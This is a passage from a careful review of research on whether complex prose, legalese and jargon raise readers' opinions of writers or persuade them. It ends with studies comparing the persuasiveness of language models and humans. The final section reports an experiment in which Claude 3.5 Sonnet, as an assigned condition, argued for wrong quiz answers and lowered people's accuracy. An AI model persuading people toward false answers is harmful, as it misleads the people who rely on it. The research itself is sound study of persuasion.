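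Later checks found a weaker relationship. In 1988, Hartley, Trueman and Meadows reviewed five such correlations, including new data of their own, and concluded that the evidence was not strong. Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, disagreed with how they had averaged the results. Weighting each correlation by sample size gives an average of only 0.05 in the direction he predicted. He preferred a simple average, which gives 0.24, because he thought sampling error was one of the least important reasons the results differed. That is hard to accept for samples as small as his ten management journals.

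He also suggested leaving out the economics journals because their readability scores were unreliable, which would raise the simple average to 0.39. For the average to rise that much when one of five results is removed, the correlation in economics must have been about −0.36, so the easier economics journals tended to have more prestige. The scores may well have been unreliable, but excluding a contrary result after seeing it is risky.

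Armstrong was right that the five results together are statistically significant, though only at the 0.05 level in a one-tailed test. The safest conclusion is that journals that are harder to read may have slightly more prestige on average. The results give very little evidence of why.

### Easier and harder versions of the same passages

Armstrong's second test is more informative, because he rewrote passages instead of comparing different journals. He made easier versions of the concluding sections of four published articles, one of them his own, by cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult words and splitting long sentences. For two of the four, he also made a harder version by doing the opposite. So he varied vocabulary, length and sentence structure together.

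He measured the result with the Gunning Fog Index, which is designed to approximate a US school grade:

grade = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Thirty-two management professors from Wharton, New York University and Columbia each read one version of each of the four passages. They knew the passages came from academic journals, but not which journals or who wrote them. They rated the competence of the research on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, with the Fog Index in brackets.

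| Subject of the article | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping and retail growth | 3.2 (9.8) | 3.9 (16.0) | 3.6 (21.6) |
| Payments for answering mail surveys | 3.7 (8.3) | 4.3 (15.4) | 4.1 (21.3) |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 (7.6) | 3.6 (14.0) | none |
| When to give up waiting in a queue | 2.9 (10.2) | 4.6 (16.7) | none |

The professors rated the easier versions, which were very simple, significantly lower than the others, with an average of 3.3 compared with 4.1 for the originals. But both harder versions also scored slightly lower than their originals, so Armstrong found no sign that making academic prose even harder raised its ratings. In his abstract, Armstrong says the more difficult passages were rated higher, which is true only if "more difficult" includes the originals.

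The penalty for simpler prose also varied by passage. The passage on queues accounts for more than half of the total difference between the easier versions and the originals, while simplifying the passage on professional services made almost no difference. The queue article is mathematical, so its simplified version may have lost technical terms that the professors expected, but one mathematical passage is not enough to tell.

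Simplifying may also have changed the content. Armstrong says he cut mostly adverbs and adjectives, and in the conclusion of a research paper these often limit a claim. "The payments probably increased replies in most groups" is a more careful statement than "The payments increased replies", and a professor could reasonably think less of a researcher who wrote the second one. Armstrong saw no change in the content, but he doesn't describe any independent check. The original did better than every rewritten version, as one would expect if rewriting did some damage whether it made the prose easier or harder. Oppenheimer's thesaurus substitutions have a similar problem, except that here it could make plain writing look bad.

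Nearly a decade later, Armstrong proposed that a text has to be hard enough to look like scientific writing, but that making it harder than this threshold gains nothing. The results for his passages fit this idea but don't test it, because he thought of it after seeing them. He cites a 1984 study by L. N. Tracy and J. A. Lee as evidence for the broader idea that difficult writing impresses readers. Tracy and Lee extended his experiment to MBA students, who rated more difficult passages as more competent (p < 0.001). A threshold would lead to this result only if the easier passages fell below it.

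The threshold could partly reconcile Armstrong's results with Oppenheimer's dissertation abstract, where shorter words slightly raised perceived intelligence. Oppenheimer's readers still found the simplified version fairly hard, whereas Armstrong's easier versions were at about an eighth- to tenth-grade level, much easier than the easiest journals. An abstract can therefore be made plainer and still look academic. But a threshold alone doesn't explain why the original abstract did worse than the simplified one, since both were presumably above it. Readers must also have disliked something about the longer words, unless they were reacting to changes in meaning.

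Economists who judged whole papers preferred the clearer versions. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, asked 30 economists to each judge ten papers by economics PhD students, five in their original form and five after language editing. No economist saw both versions of the same paper, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. The economists rated the edited papers higher in quality and were more willing to accept them for a conference.

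The blog post *Writing Matters* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) quotes effect sizes from an earlier draft. Editing raised the overall rating by 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations, and the chance of acceptance for a conference by 8.4 percentage points. Writing experts judged the edited papers to be easier to read (by 0.53 standard deviations) and more concise (by 0.50), and to have fewer mistakes (by 0.67, the largest improvement). The benefits were particularly large for papers that had been poorly written.

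Feld and colleagues show the effect of good editing as a whole, and the correction of errors could account for much of it. Two of the three authors worked for Write Limited, a writing consultancy, so they had an interest in the result. Still, their study is better evidence than Armstrong's of what happens when academics submit clearer papers, because the economists read papers rather than isolated conclusions, and the editors improved the writing without aiming for an eighth-grade level. Academics may well mark down prose that is much simpler than they are used to, but that doesn't mean they reward colleagues for being hard to understand.

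### Varied vocabulary

A writer can also show a large vocabulary without using long words. Communication researchers call this lexical diversity and often measure it with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Even sentences made up entirely of one-syllable words can have very different ratios. "The dog saw the cat and the cat saw the dog" has 11 words but only five different ones, so its ratio is 0.45. "My old dog ran off but we got him back by six" has 12 words, all different, so its ratio is 1.

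In the 1970s James Bradac and colleagues varied how diverse the vocabulary of a message was and asked people to judge the speaker or writer. People generally judged those who used a more diverse vocabulary to be more competent. Judgments of competence are closer to judgments of intelligence than ratings of a text's quality are, so these experiments bear directly on whether vocabulary can impress people.

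These studies give little support to needless complexity. Replacing every "use" with "utilize" makes a text longer but no more varied. Alternating between the two words makes it both longer and more varied, so a reader's good opinion of the result would not show which change had helped. Readers may be impressed by a writer with a large vocabulary and annoyed by one who picks the longest word, in which case Bradac's and Oppenheimer's results are compatible.

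### Empty sentences in easy and hard fonts

Some people find depth in sentences that have no clear meaning. In 2015 Pennycook and colleagues asked people how profound they found computer-generated sentences that were grammatical but empty, like "Hidden energy awakens the silence of potential" (an invented example). People with lower verbal intelligence tended to find them more profound. Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, tested whether a hard-to-read font would make such sentences seem more or less profound.

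The researchers kept the words the same and varied only the font, using either Calibri, which is easy to read, or Vladimir Script, which imitates flowing handwriting. Each participant saw half of the texts in each font. Participants rated the texts, not their authors, on how profound, meaningful, understandable and believable they were, and the researchers averaged the four ratings.

| Study | Participants | Texts | Easy font | Hard font | p |
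|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 60 empty sentences | 4.84 | 4.66 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 141 | 20 paragraphs of imitation postmodernist theory | 5.11 | 4.92 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 250 | The same 60 sentences | 3.65 | 3.48 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 185 | 10 empty sentences and 10 inspirational quotes | 4.59 | 4.49 | 0.13 |

The hard font lowered the average rating by just under 0.2 points in the first three studies. In the fourth, the difference was smaller and not significant.

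One of the four ratings was how understandable the text was, and a hard-to-read font could easily lower that rating without making the text seem less profound. Tracy and colleagues justify averaging the four ratings by showing that they are highly correlated, but they calculated the correlations after combining each person's ratings across both fonts. The correlations therefore show that people who found the sentences more understandable also found them more profound, but not that the font affected both ratings.

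The ratings in the first two studies may also measure profundity less well than they seem to. Participants' superstition scores correlated at about 0.8 with their profundity ratings, which is remarkably high for two different questionnaires. Among the students in Study 4, the correlation was only 0.32 for the empty sentences. Some of the 0.8 correlation could come from people who tend to rate everything highly. That habit wouldn't create a difference between fonts, because everyone saw both, but it does make the high averages poor evidence that people were impressed.

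Tracy and colleagues think that hard print makes people read more analytically and notice that the sentences are empty. Participants weren't skipping the hard font, since they spent longer on it (typically 11.3 seconds per sentence in Study 3, compared with 9.9 for the easier font). But handwriting-like letters take longer to decipher whether or not the reader is thinking critically. A simpler explanation is that statements seem truer and more familiar when they are easy to read, and hard print removes this small advantage.

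Study 4 could have separated these explanations. If a hard-to-read font helps readers detect nonsense, it should lower the ratings of empty sentences more than those of real quotes. In the main analysis it did not (p = 0.67). An interaction appeared only when the researchers took reading time into account. Among sentences in the hard-to-read font, longer reading went with lower ratings for the empty ones but not for the quotes. However, the researchers didn't assign reading times, and people may spend longer on a sentence because they already find it suspicious, so this analysis can't show that the extra time caused the lower ratings.

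The students also rated the real quotes about a point higher than the empty sentences (5.01 compared with 4.07), roughly ten times the difference between the fonts. A grand style therefore didn't make up for a lack of content. The four studies don't show how much the grand style itself contributed, because none of them included a plainly worded version for comparison, and an empty sentence has no content to put more plainly.

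The results count against the idea that a feeling of difficulty is enough to make a text seem deep. Tracy and colleagues told participants in Study 1 that the task measured people's experience of the profound, which might be expected to make readers take difficulty for depth. The hard-to-read font still lowered the ratings slightly.

These results also fit badly with Oppenheimer's explanation of his low-toner experiment, that readers overcorrected and judged the essay generously because the cause of the difficulty was obvious. People who saw the font change from one sentence to the next could easily have noticed that it was making the text harder to read, but if they did, they didn't overcorrect for it.

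## Legal language and plain English as judged by judges and lawyers

Most people find legal documents hard partly because they don't know the words. Judges and lawyers know them, so if they also think less of a dense legal text, unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole reason. Since the 1980s, several researchers have shown judges and lawyers similar legal content in plain English and in legalese, the traditional style of long sentences and archaic formulas such as "comes now the plaintiff". These readers have usually rated the plain versions higher. But the researchers mostly asked whether a text was persuasive or well written, and much less about the writer.

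### Two passages from California courts

Benson and Kessler (1987), in *Legalese v. Plain English*, surveyed ten judges and 33 research attorneys, who help the judges analyse the arguments that lawyers file, at the California Court of Appeal in Los Angeles. Benson and Kessler took two short passages that lawyers had filed in California courts and rewrote them in plain English. Half of the participants read the originals and half read the rewrites.

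In one passage, a lawyer complains that a trial judge asked the jury for a single yes or no to a statement that combined several elements of the crime (the separate things a prosecutor must prove). The original, which Benson reprints in *Plain English Comes to Court*, is one 78-word sentence that calls the statement a "compound proposition, fully capable of disjunctive answer". The plain version has two sentences, of 25 and 28 words, and keeps the legal terms "essential element" and "due process". It also argues the point better, because it explains that the defendant had a right to be acquitted if he was innocent of any one element, which the original leaves readers to work out.

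Readers of the legalese were much more likely to call the passages or their writers unpersuasive, ineffective and incomprehensible, and more likely to think that the writers did not come from a prestigious law firm. The survey supports a narrower claim than the one Benson made to lawyers, that judges suspect "linguistic, and perhaps legal, incompetence" behind legalese. Working for a prestigious firm is a sign of ability, but readers can guess where a lawyer works without judging the lawyer's intelligence.

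Flammer (2010), in *Persuading Judges*, points out that fewer than a quarter of the participants were judges, that they all came from one court in a big city, and that the passages were very short. With only two passages, the result may also depend on how bad the originals were. People who read legal arguments for a living and call a passage incomprehensible may be objecting more to its failure to communicate than to its style.

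### A survey of 800 judges

Flammer, a trial lawyer, wanted a larger test with longer texts than three earlier surveys of judges had used. In those surveys, judges read six pairs of brief passages and preferred the plain version 85% of the time in Michigan, 86% in Florida and 82% in Louisiana. Flammer doubted that choosing between isolated sentences showed what persuades a judge. Professionals can also reward a different style from the one they say they like. He cites a 1981 study in which college English teachers gave higher grades to papers with complicated syntax than to simpler ones.

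Flammer sent a survey to 800 randomly chosen judges, 200 from each of four groups. Every judge received an excerpt in legalese, adapted from a real court filing, that opposed a request to suspend some court orders during an appeal. Half also received a plain English version, and the other half received what he called an informal version, which had contractions, the first person and phrases like "What's more". He varied the order of the two excerpts and asked the judges which was more likely to persuade them. In all, 292 judges (37%) replied.

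| Judges | Preferred plain English to legalese | Preferred informal version to legalese |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial | 52% | 53% |
| Federal appellate | 73% | 58% |
| State trial | 72% | 53% |
| State appellate | 65% | 69% |
| All | 66% | 58% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall preference for plain English runs from about 58% to 74%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a third of the judges chose the legalese, and federal trial judges split almost evenly. For the informal version, the interval runs from about 50% to 66%, so the evidence that judges preferred it is weak. Flammer later suggested that the informal version did eight points worse than the plain one because it used contractions. Several judges complained about the contractions, but different judges rated the two versions, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six.

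Judges who dislike bad legal writing may have been keener to reply to Flammer, because his letter said that he was researching persuasive legal writing. Flammer himself saw no reason to think that the judges who replied had different preferences from those who didn't.

The plain version also differed from the legalese in much more than its words. It was 2½ pages long instead of 3¼, its sentences averaged 17.8 words instead of 25.2, and it set out the four main points as a list. The legal vocabulary hardly changed, and both versions contain "movant", "threshold inquiry" and "reversible error". Passive sentences fell only from 8% to 6%.

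Flammer improved the argument too. Both versions mention that a judge had praised the parties' filings, but only the plain version explains that this matters because the opponent was treating the praise as a sign that he would win his appeal. The legalese version also opens with a garbled sentence that names the document twice. The judges were therefore choosing a shorter, better organised and better argued document, and many would presumably have done so whatever they thought of legalese.

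Flammer didn't ask the judges about the writer, but some commented anyway. One wrote that the legalese read "like someone trying to 'sound' like an attorney", and another called it "more polished". The first comment suggests that a reader can hold legalese against the writer because it seems pretentious, not only because it takes effort to read. A third judge objected to the idea that style persuades, saying that the outcome depends on the merits. That judge's court had ruled for people who submitted handwritten arguments without a lawyer.

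### Contracts with and without legalese

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson ran a better-controlled test with contracts. To find out what makes contracts unusual, they first analysed about ten million words and compared contracts with nine other kinds of English (*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, 2022). Contracts had far more rare jargon, passives, unusual capital letters and clauses embedded in the middle of sentences.

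In *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), the same researchers gave lawyers contract excerpts that had these features, or versions meant to have the same meaning without them. There were twelve pairs, according to Big Think. In the first experiment, 105 US lawyers read excerpts and answered questions about them. They recalled about 45% of the legalese and just over 50% of the plain English, MIT News reports in *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*. In an earlier experiment, people without legal training had recalled less of both, about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain versions.

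In the second experiment, more than 100 other lawyers rated the plain versions of the excerpts higher in quality and thought that they and their clients would be more likely to sign them. They thought the two styles were equally enforceable, but were more willing to hire the plain version's drafter.

The hiring question is the closest the researchers came to asking about the writer. Like an admissions decision, it combines several judgments, and a lawyer might want to hire someone who drafts clear contracts without thinking that person especially intelligent. But the answers are relevant to one explanation for legalese, that lawyers use it to sound "lawyerly" to their colleagues. Legalese seems to backfire if that is their aim, though they may still try it, as Oppenheimer's students did.

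Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contracts, criticised the study in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. He discussed one pair of excerpts and thought the legalese version, which used "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore", was a caricature. Adams searched 60 days of contracts in the US securities regulator's database and found these words in 13, 21 and 201 contracts respectively, while "hereunder" appeared in more than 9,000. He considered the "simple" version ordinary legalese.

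If the other pairs were similar, the lawyers were rejecting text worse than they normally read. The study would then be weaker evidence of whether they would like contracts that are plainer than usual. Oppenheimer's most complex admissions essays had the same weakness.

### Embedded clauses and other difficult features

An embedded clause interrupts another clause, so the reader has to remember the start of the sentence while waiting for the rest. An invented example is "The tenant, if the landlord, who must reply within ten days, agrees to the repairs, may deduct their cost from the rent." Thirteen words separate "tenant" from "may deduct", and a second embedded clause separates "landlord" from "agrees". Without the embedding, it could read "The tenant may deduct the cost of repairs from the rent if the landlord agrees to them. The landlord must reply within ten days." This version is two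 words longer and its vocabulary is no simpler, but most people will find it much easier to follow.

Knowing the law doesn't remove this burden on memory, which may be why lawyers struggle with legalese even though they know its words. The researchers' 2022 results support this explanation. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) reports that embedded clauses hurt recall of legalese more than passives or unusual capitals did.

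However, that result is about recall. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers removed all the difficult features together, so we can't tell from the ratings which of them the lawyers disliked. The lawyers might have forgotten details because of the embedded clauses and marked down the drafter because of "hereinbefore". To find out, a researcher would need to collect ratings of the drafter for versions with only the rare words, only the embedded clauses, or only the passives.

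In the 2024 paper, Martínez and colleagues also examined why people write this way. They asked 200 people to write either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of one for foreign visitors. People embedded more clauses in laws than in stories, or even in descriptions with similar content. The researchers' explanation, the "magic spell hypothesis", is that a law may use unusual language to signal its power to change things, just as a spell may rhyme.

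The participants may have been imitating laws they had seen. The researchers measured what people wrote, not how readers reacted, so the experiments don't show that convoluted laws seem more authoritative.

In 2023 the researchers favoured a different explanation, that lawyers copy old contracts and insert new conditions into existing sentences. The 2024 results don't support this, because people who revised a draft to add details didn't embed more clauses than people who had all the details from the start. But revising one's own short draft once is very different from amending a template that many lawyers have already altered, so copying may still matter in practice.

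### Whether plain versions lose precision

In the 2023 study, lawyers did not rate the plain contracts as less enforceable. They probably would have if they had thought the rewriting removed something legally important. The ratings are therefore some evidence against the usual defence of legalese, which is that its terms have exact meanings that a plain version would lose.

Adams objects that asking lawyers about enforceability was pointless, since two versions of a contract that mean the same thing must be equally enforceable. The objection goes too far, because lawyers could have believed otherwise, and that would have given them a reason to keep using legalese. The ratings are useful evidence of what lawyers believe. They are weaker evidence about precision, because two enforceable contracts can still commit the parties to different things.

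Adams's other objection is stronger. The excerpts he saw did not include phrases such as "time of the essence" or "consequential damages", which many lawyers would be reluctant to give up because they think these phrases have particular legal effects. It would have been hard for the researchers to include them, because a version without them would arguably have a different meaning. The study therefore doesn't test the defence of legalese where it is most plausible. Adams himself doesn't think these phrases are precise, and says lawyers often end up fighting over them.

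Plain rewriting can introduce mistakes. In Benson and Kessler's passage about the jury, the complaint in the original is about a statement with "more than one" element of the crime. The plain version repeats this in its first sentence, but its second sentence says that the judge combined "all of the major elements", which is a different claim. Readers still preferred the plain version, so their preference for a plain text is not evidence that it has kept the meaning of the original.

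Asking lawyers to check each pair for differences in meaning would be more informative. *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents* describes a small check of this kind. The researchers used a language model to simplify the consent forms of 15 large US teaching hospitals. Three of the researchers, all doctors, agreed that the content remained comparable, and a lawyer who defends malpractice cases judged every simplified form to be as legally sufficient as the original. This is encouraging, but it is one lawyer's opinion about one kind of form. A harder test would be to give lawyers possible disputes and see whether they reached the same answers from both versions.

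### The campaign for plain English

Judges and lawyers may also prefer plain English because people have been telling them to use it for decades. Flammer traces the plain English movement to David Mellinkoff's 1963 book *The Language of the Law*. By the 1970s, several US states required plain English in consumer contracts. Flammer didn't use the terms "plain English" or "legalese" in his survey, but many judges would have recognised the contrast as soon as they saw "COMES NOW" in capitals. One told him about a talk called "Comes Now the Idiot" that the judge had given on effective writing.

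Some of the researchers also campaigned for plain English. In 1985, two years before his study with Kessler, Benson published an article calling for the end of legalese. Joseph Kimble, who helped run the surveys in Michigan, Florida and Louisiana, edited a bar journal column that promoted plain English. Flammer hoped his article would move legal writing in the same direction. Their advocacy doesn't make their data wrong, but they also chose the legalese and wrote the plain versions. The comparison would have been fairer if a skilled defender of the traditional style had written the formal version.

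Flammer notes that law students spend three years reading court opinions in legalese and may come to believe that lawyers have to write like that. The plain-English campaign doesn't seem to have changed statutes much. Martínez (2024), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, analysed every law that Congress passed from 1951 to 2022 and found that they remained much more complex than other kinds of English. Lawyers are therefore used to legalese, yet most of those in these studies still preferred plain English. Academics have had similar exposure to difficult prose, but Armstrong's management professors rated the research in very simple passages as less competent.

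The plain-English campaign can explain the ratings more easily than the recall results. It can teach lawyers that legalese is bad style, but that lesson is less likely to worsen their memory of a contract. Ratings and recall aren't completely separate, since one of Flammer's judges admitted that the convoluted style had led to skimming. Still, experts in a field without such a campaign might find embedded clauses just as hard to remember but think competent colleagues write that way.

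## Technical terms and whether lay readers are persuaded

Judges and lawyers can often tell whether a difficult legal text makes a good argument. Someone reading about a disease they have never studied usually can't, and technical terms make the argument even harder to follow. Such a reader might distrust the text, or take the terms as a sign of expertise and believe it.

Researchers who have tested how technical terms affect lay readers have mostly measured persuasion, meaning whether readers come to agree with a text's claim. Persuasion is different from accuracy, which is whether readers accept true claims and reject false ones. A plain text that persuades readers of a false claim makes them less accurate.

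### The easiness effect

Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, ran two experiments in which laypeople read short arguments for scientific claims, including causal claims about medical issues. One version of a text was full of technical terms, and another replaced them with familiar words. An invented example is "Aspirin inhibits platelet aggregation" and "Aspirin stops bits of the blood from sticking together". The second sentence is easier to read, but the biology is just as complicated.

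Readers agreed more with the easy arguments than with the difficult ones. After reading the easy arguments, they were also more confident in their own judgment of the claim and less inclined to ask an expert. Scharrer and her colleagues call this the easiness effect. They made up the claims so that readers would have no prior knowledge of them. Recognising a true claim therefore can't explain why readers agreed more with the easy arguments.

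It is partly reasonable for readers to be persuaded more by an argument they can follow, since they have little reason to be moved by one they can't. But they are mistaken if they conclude that understanding a short text is enough to judge whether its claim is correct. Readers' higher confidence suggests that some of them do this, but it doesn't show that they judge worse. An experiment could test that by giving people good and bad arguments, with and without technical terms, and measuring how well they tell the good from the bad.

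In 2017 Scharrer and colleagues also found the effect with real articles, some for the general public and some for experts, rather than texts written for research. They recruited 73 Germans with a range of educational backgrounds and an average age of 34, according to Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that people who read the expert articles were less likely to make a firm recommendation without deferring to an expert. But real articles for the two audiences differ in much more than jargon, so this study is weaker evidence about technical terms than the 2012 experiments.

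Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found part of the effect in animated videos. They showed 179 German university students who were not studying psychology four videos about psychology studies, narrated from either the original abstracts or plain summaries. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement rated | Plain summary | Scientific abstract | p |
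|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 | below 0.001 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | below 0.001 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.027 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.19 |

Even after the plain videos, students on average rated their ability to evaluate the study below the midpoint of the scale. The plain summaries made them somewhat more confident, but most evidently still knew that a two-minute cartoon hadn't made them experts, so "seduction" is a strong word for the effect.

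The effect is hard to get rid of. Half of the conditions in the video experiment began with a 4.5-minute film that explained the easiness effect and how to resist it, but the film made no detectable difference. Salzmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Scharrer and others gave people false but plausible texts, some with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings lowered agreement, but the easy texts still persuaded people more than the difficult ones. This experiment is better evidence of harm than those with obscure or true claims, because people who agreed with these texts were mistaken.

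Technical writing can also gain credibility from its references and details of methods, which Salzmann and colleagues describe as a "scientificness effect". In one direct comparison, these features raised credibility and easier language did not. A writer can provide references without using jargon, so a text could benefit from both these features and easy language. But an experiment that compares a journal abstract with a popular article changes both at once, and one change may raise credibility while the other lowers it.

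### Readers who already hold a view

People often have an opinion on a scientific claim before they read about it. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested whether easy wording still affects how such readers judge a claim. They selected 43 German students who strongly believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to human activity, such as clearing forests, and two to natural causes, such as cycles in the sun's activity. One text of each kind used many technical terms and abbreviations, and the other replaced them with familiar words. All four stated the claim itself in plain language, so students could tell whether it fitted their beliefs.

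All the ratings below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, technical | Clashes, easy | Clashes, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before reading | 5.58 | 5.30 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| Agreement after reading | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in judging from present knowledge | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
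| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Scharrer and colleagues conclude that ease matters only when the claim fits what readers already believe. For credibility and confidence, the table supports them. When the text agreed with the students, the easy version raised the author's credibility by 1.45 points, compared with 0.24 when it disagreed. Students wanted an expert less after an easy text than after a technical one, but again only if it agreed with them. (The article's prose reverses the direction of this last result, but its table and its discussion agree.)

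The results for agreement don't support this conclusion. After reading, the gap between the easy and technical versions was 0.84 points for claims that fitted the students' beliefs and 0.21 for claims that clashed. But the groups of ratings already differed before anyone had read a text, presumably by chance. If we look at how far each text moved the students, the picture changes:

- Claims that fitted: +0.05 after the easy text and −0.51 after the technical one, a difference of 0.56.
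- Claims that clashed: +0.53 after the easy text and +0.07 after the technical one, a difference of 0.46.

Easy wording helped the argument by about half a point in both cases, and prior belief did not significantly change this effect either. With 43 students the estimates are rough, but the study gives no good reason to think that prior belief protects people from being persuaded by easy text. Prior belief seems mainly to stop them from giving the author credit or feeling sure of themselves.

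On the clashing claims, students also moved in the wrong direction. They mostly disagreed that natural causes are driving climate change, a claim climate scientists reject, but they disagreed slightly less after an easy text than after a technical one. For the claims that fitted, the easy text hardly raised agreement, while the jargon in the technical text lowered students' agreement with something true that they had believed a few minutes earlier.

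After reading a technical text, about a third of the students gave its difficulty as a reason for their judgment, whichever side the text took. So at least some of the effect of jargon is a deliberate response, rather than a feeling of difficulty that people misread without noticing.

Plain wording may have a different effect with political policies, pushing readers' opinions further apart. Goldberg and Carmichael (2017) asked people to read policies that matched or opposed their political beliefs, written in simple or complex language. As Scharrer and colleagues describe the results, simple language led people to give more favourable ratings to policies they agreed with and to reject more strongly those they disagreed with.

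One explanation for this is that Goldberg and Carmichael simplified the whole text, including the parts that showed which side the policy was on. Readers of the complex version may not have been sure whether the policy was one they liked, and people who aren't sure tend to give middling ratings. Scharrer and colleagues raise this objection, which is why they kept the claim plain in every version of their climate texts. They also point out that people don't need an expert to tell them whether a policy fits their values, so readers' confidence in that judgment is more justified.

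*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Rennekamp wrote more and less readable versions of a company's financial report. The more readable version made people judge the company more positively when the news was good and more negatively when it was bad. The stronger reactions were probably more accurate, because investors ought to respond to bad news. Plain language can therefore be a disadvantage for someone with a weak case, because readers will find the weakness sooner.

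### Jargon, definitions and confidence

In studies published in 2019 and 2020, Bullock, Shulman and colleagues gave members of the public descriptions of new technologies, such as surgical robots, with or without jargon. Jargon made the descriptions feel harder to process. Readers who found them harder resisted the message more, thought the technologies riskier and were less willing to support them.

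Some readers of the jargon versions could see definitions of the terms, but they still found the text harder than other readers found the plain version. This isn't very surprising, because a reader who stops to look up a word has more to read and loses track of the sentence. Definitions may still be useful, because how hard a text feels is a poor measure of what someone has learned, and a reader may learn what a term means but still find the page unpleasant.

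Jargon also affected how readers saw themselves. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, report that in an earlier experiment of this kind, people who found a science message easier to read were more likely to describe themselves as a "science person". Other researchers have found that simpler language makes people feel more knowledgeable about politics and health. Scharrer and her colleagues consider such confidence dangerous because a short text can't supply the background needed to judge a scientific claim, but Shulman's group sees a possible benefit because people who feel capable may pay more attention.

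Fort and Shulman tried to find out which it is by measuring accuracy directly with a signal detection task, in which people label a mixture of true and false statements. This separates the ability to tell the two apart from a general tendency to say "true". Suppose two people each say "true" to 80% of the true statements, but the first also says it to 80% of the false ones and the second to only 20%. An experiment that measured only agreement with true statements would give them the same score, even though the first person can't tell true statements from false ones.

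Before testing how well 1,019 people could spot misinformation, Fort and Shulman gave them an easy or hard task. Some read a message about technology regulation in simple or pedantic words, and others listed either two or eight leaders of technology companies. Participants found the easy tasks easier, as intended. People who reported more ease felt more able to understand current events, and those who felt more able were better at spotting misinformation.

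The link between confidence and accuracy has the same weakness as Oppenheimer's mediation analysis, because people who follow the news closely will probably feel more able to understand it and also recognise more false stories. The ease also came from an earlier task rather than from the misinformation, so the experiment doesn't show that people detect a falsehood better when it is itself easy to read.

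There is some evidence that readers are worse at noticing errors when text is easy to read. Fort and Shulman cite an experiment in which people answered the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The ark was Noah's, and people noticed the error more often when the question was in a font that was hard to read. But one trick question in an awkward font is weak evidence about jargon, because an unfamiliar term can hide what readers would need to notice.

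### Arguments written by language models

The easiness effect suggests that language models should persuade people less when they write more complicated prose. An early comparison appeared to contradict this. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. Arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had persuaded people about as well as arguments by humans, even though they were harder to read, with an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.3 compared with 12.2 for the human arguments.

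They also had a more varied vocabulary. Carrasco-Farré calls his measure of this "perplexity", but it has nothing to do with how predictable a language model finds the text. He calculated it from how often each word occurs within an argument:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and perplexity = 2^H

where p(x) is the share of the argument's words that are the word x. The result is roughly the number of different words the argument would have if it used them all equally often. It was 111 for Claude's arguments and 103 for the human ones.

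The reported confidence intervals for these differences are too narrow. Carrasco-Farré has 672 responses to Claude's arguments, three times the 224 arguments expected from 56 claims and four kinds of prompt, and every word count he prints is a multiple of three. He therefore seems to have counted each argument three times, once for each reader. Correcting for this would widen the 95% confidence interval for the difference in grade from 0.8–1.4 to about 0.6–1.6, so Claude's arguments would still be harder to read by the formula. But a difference of about one grade is no larger than the formula's error for a single text, even at its best, and readers may not have noticed it.

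Equal persuasiveness doesn't show that difficulty had no effect. Claude's arguments also used more moral language, and they may have had better reasons or fewer mistakes. Any of these could have made up for a small loss from harder prose. Carrasco-Farré says he wasn't trying to establish what caused the persuasion. To do that, researchers would have to vary only the wording of the same AI argument, as Scharrer and colleagues did with medical texts.

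Claude 3 Opus is now several generations old, and later comparisons between AI and humans have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the available studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness, though results varied a lot between studies. In two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), charity appeals written by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than appeals written by people. The appeals were at most 280 characters long, so the difference can't be due to the model writing more.

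*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that an argument can be persuasive without being accurate. People took a two-choice quiz while chatting with a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and human partners earned money for succeeding. The table gives the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

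| Partner | Arguing for the correct answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 |

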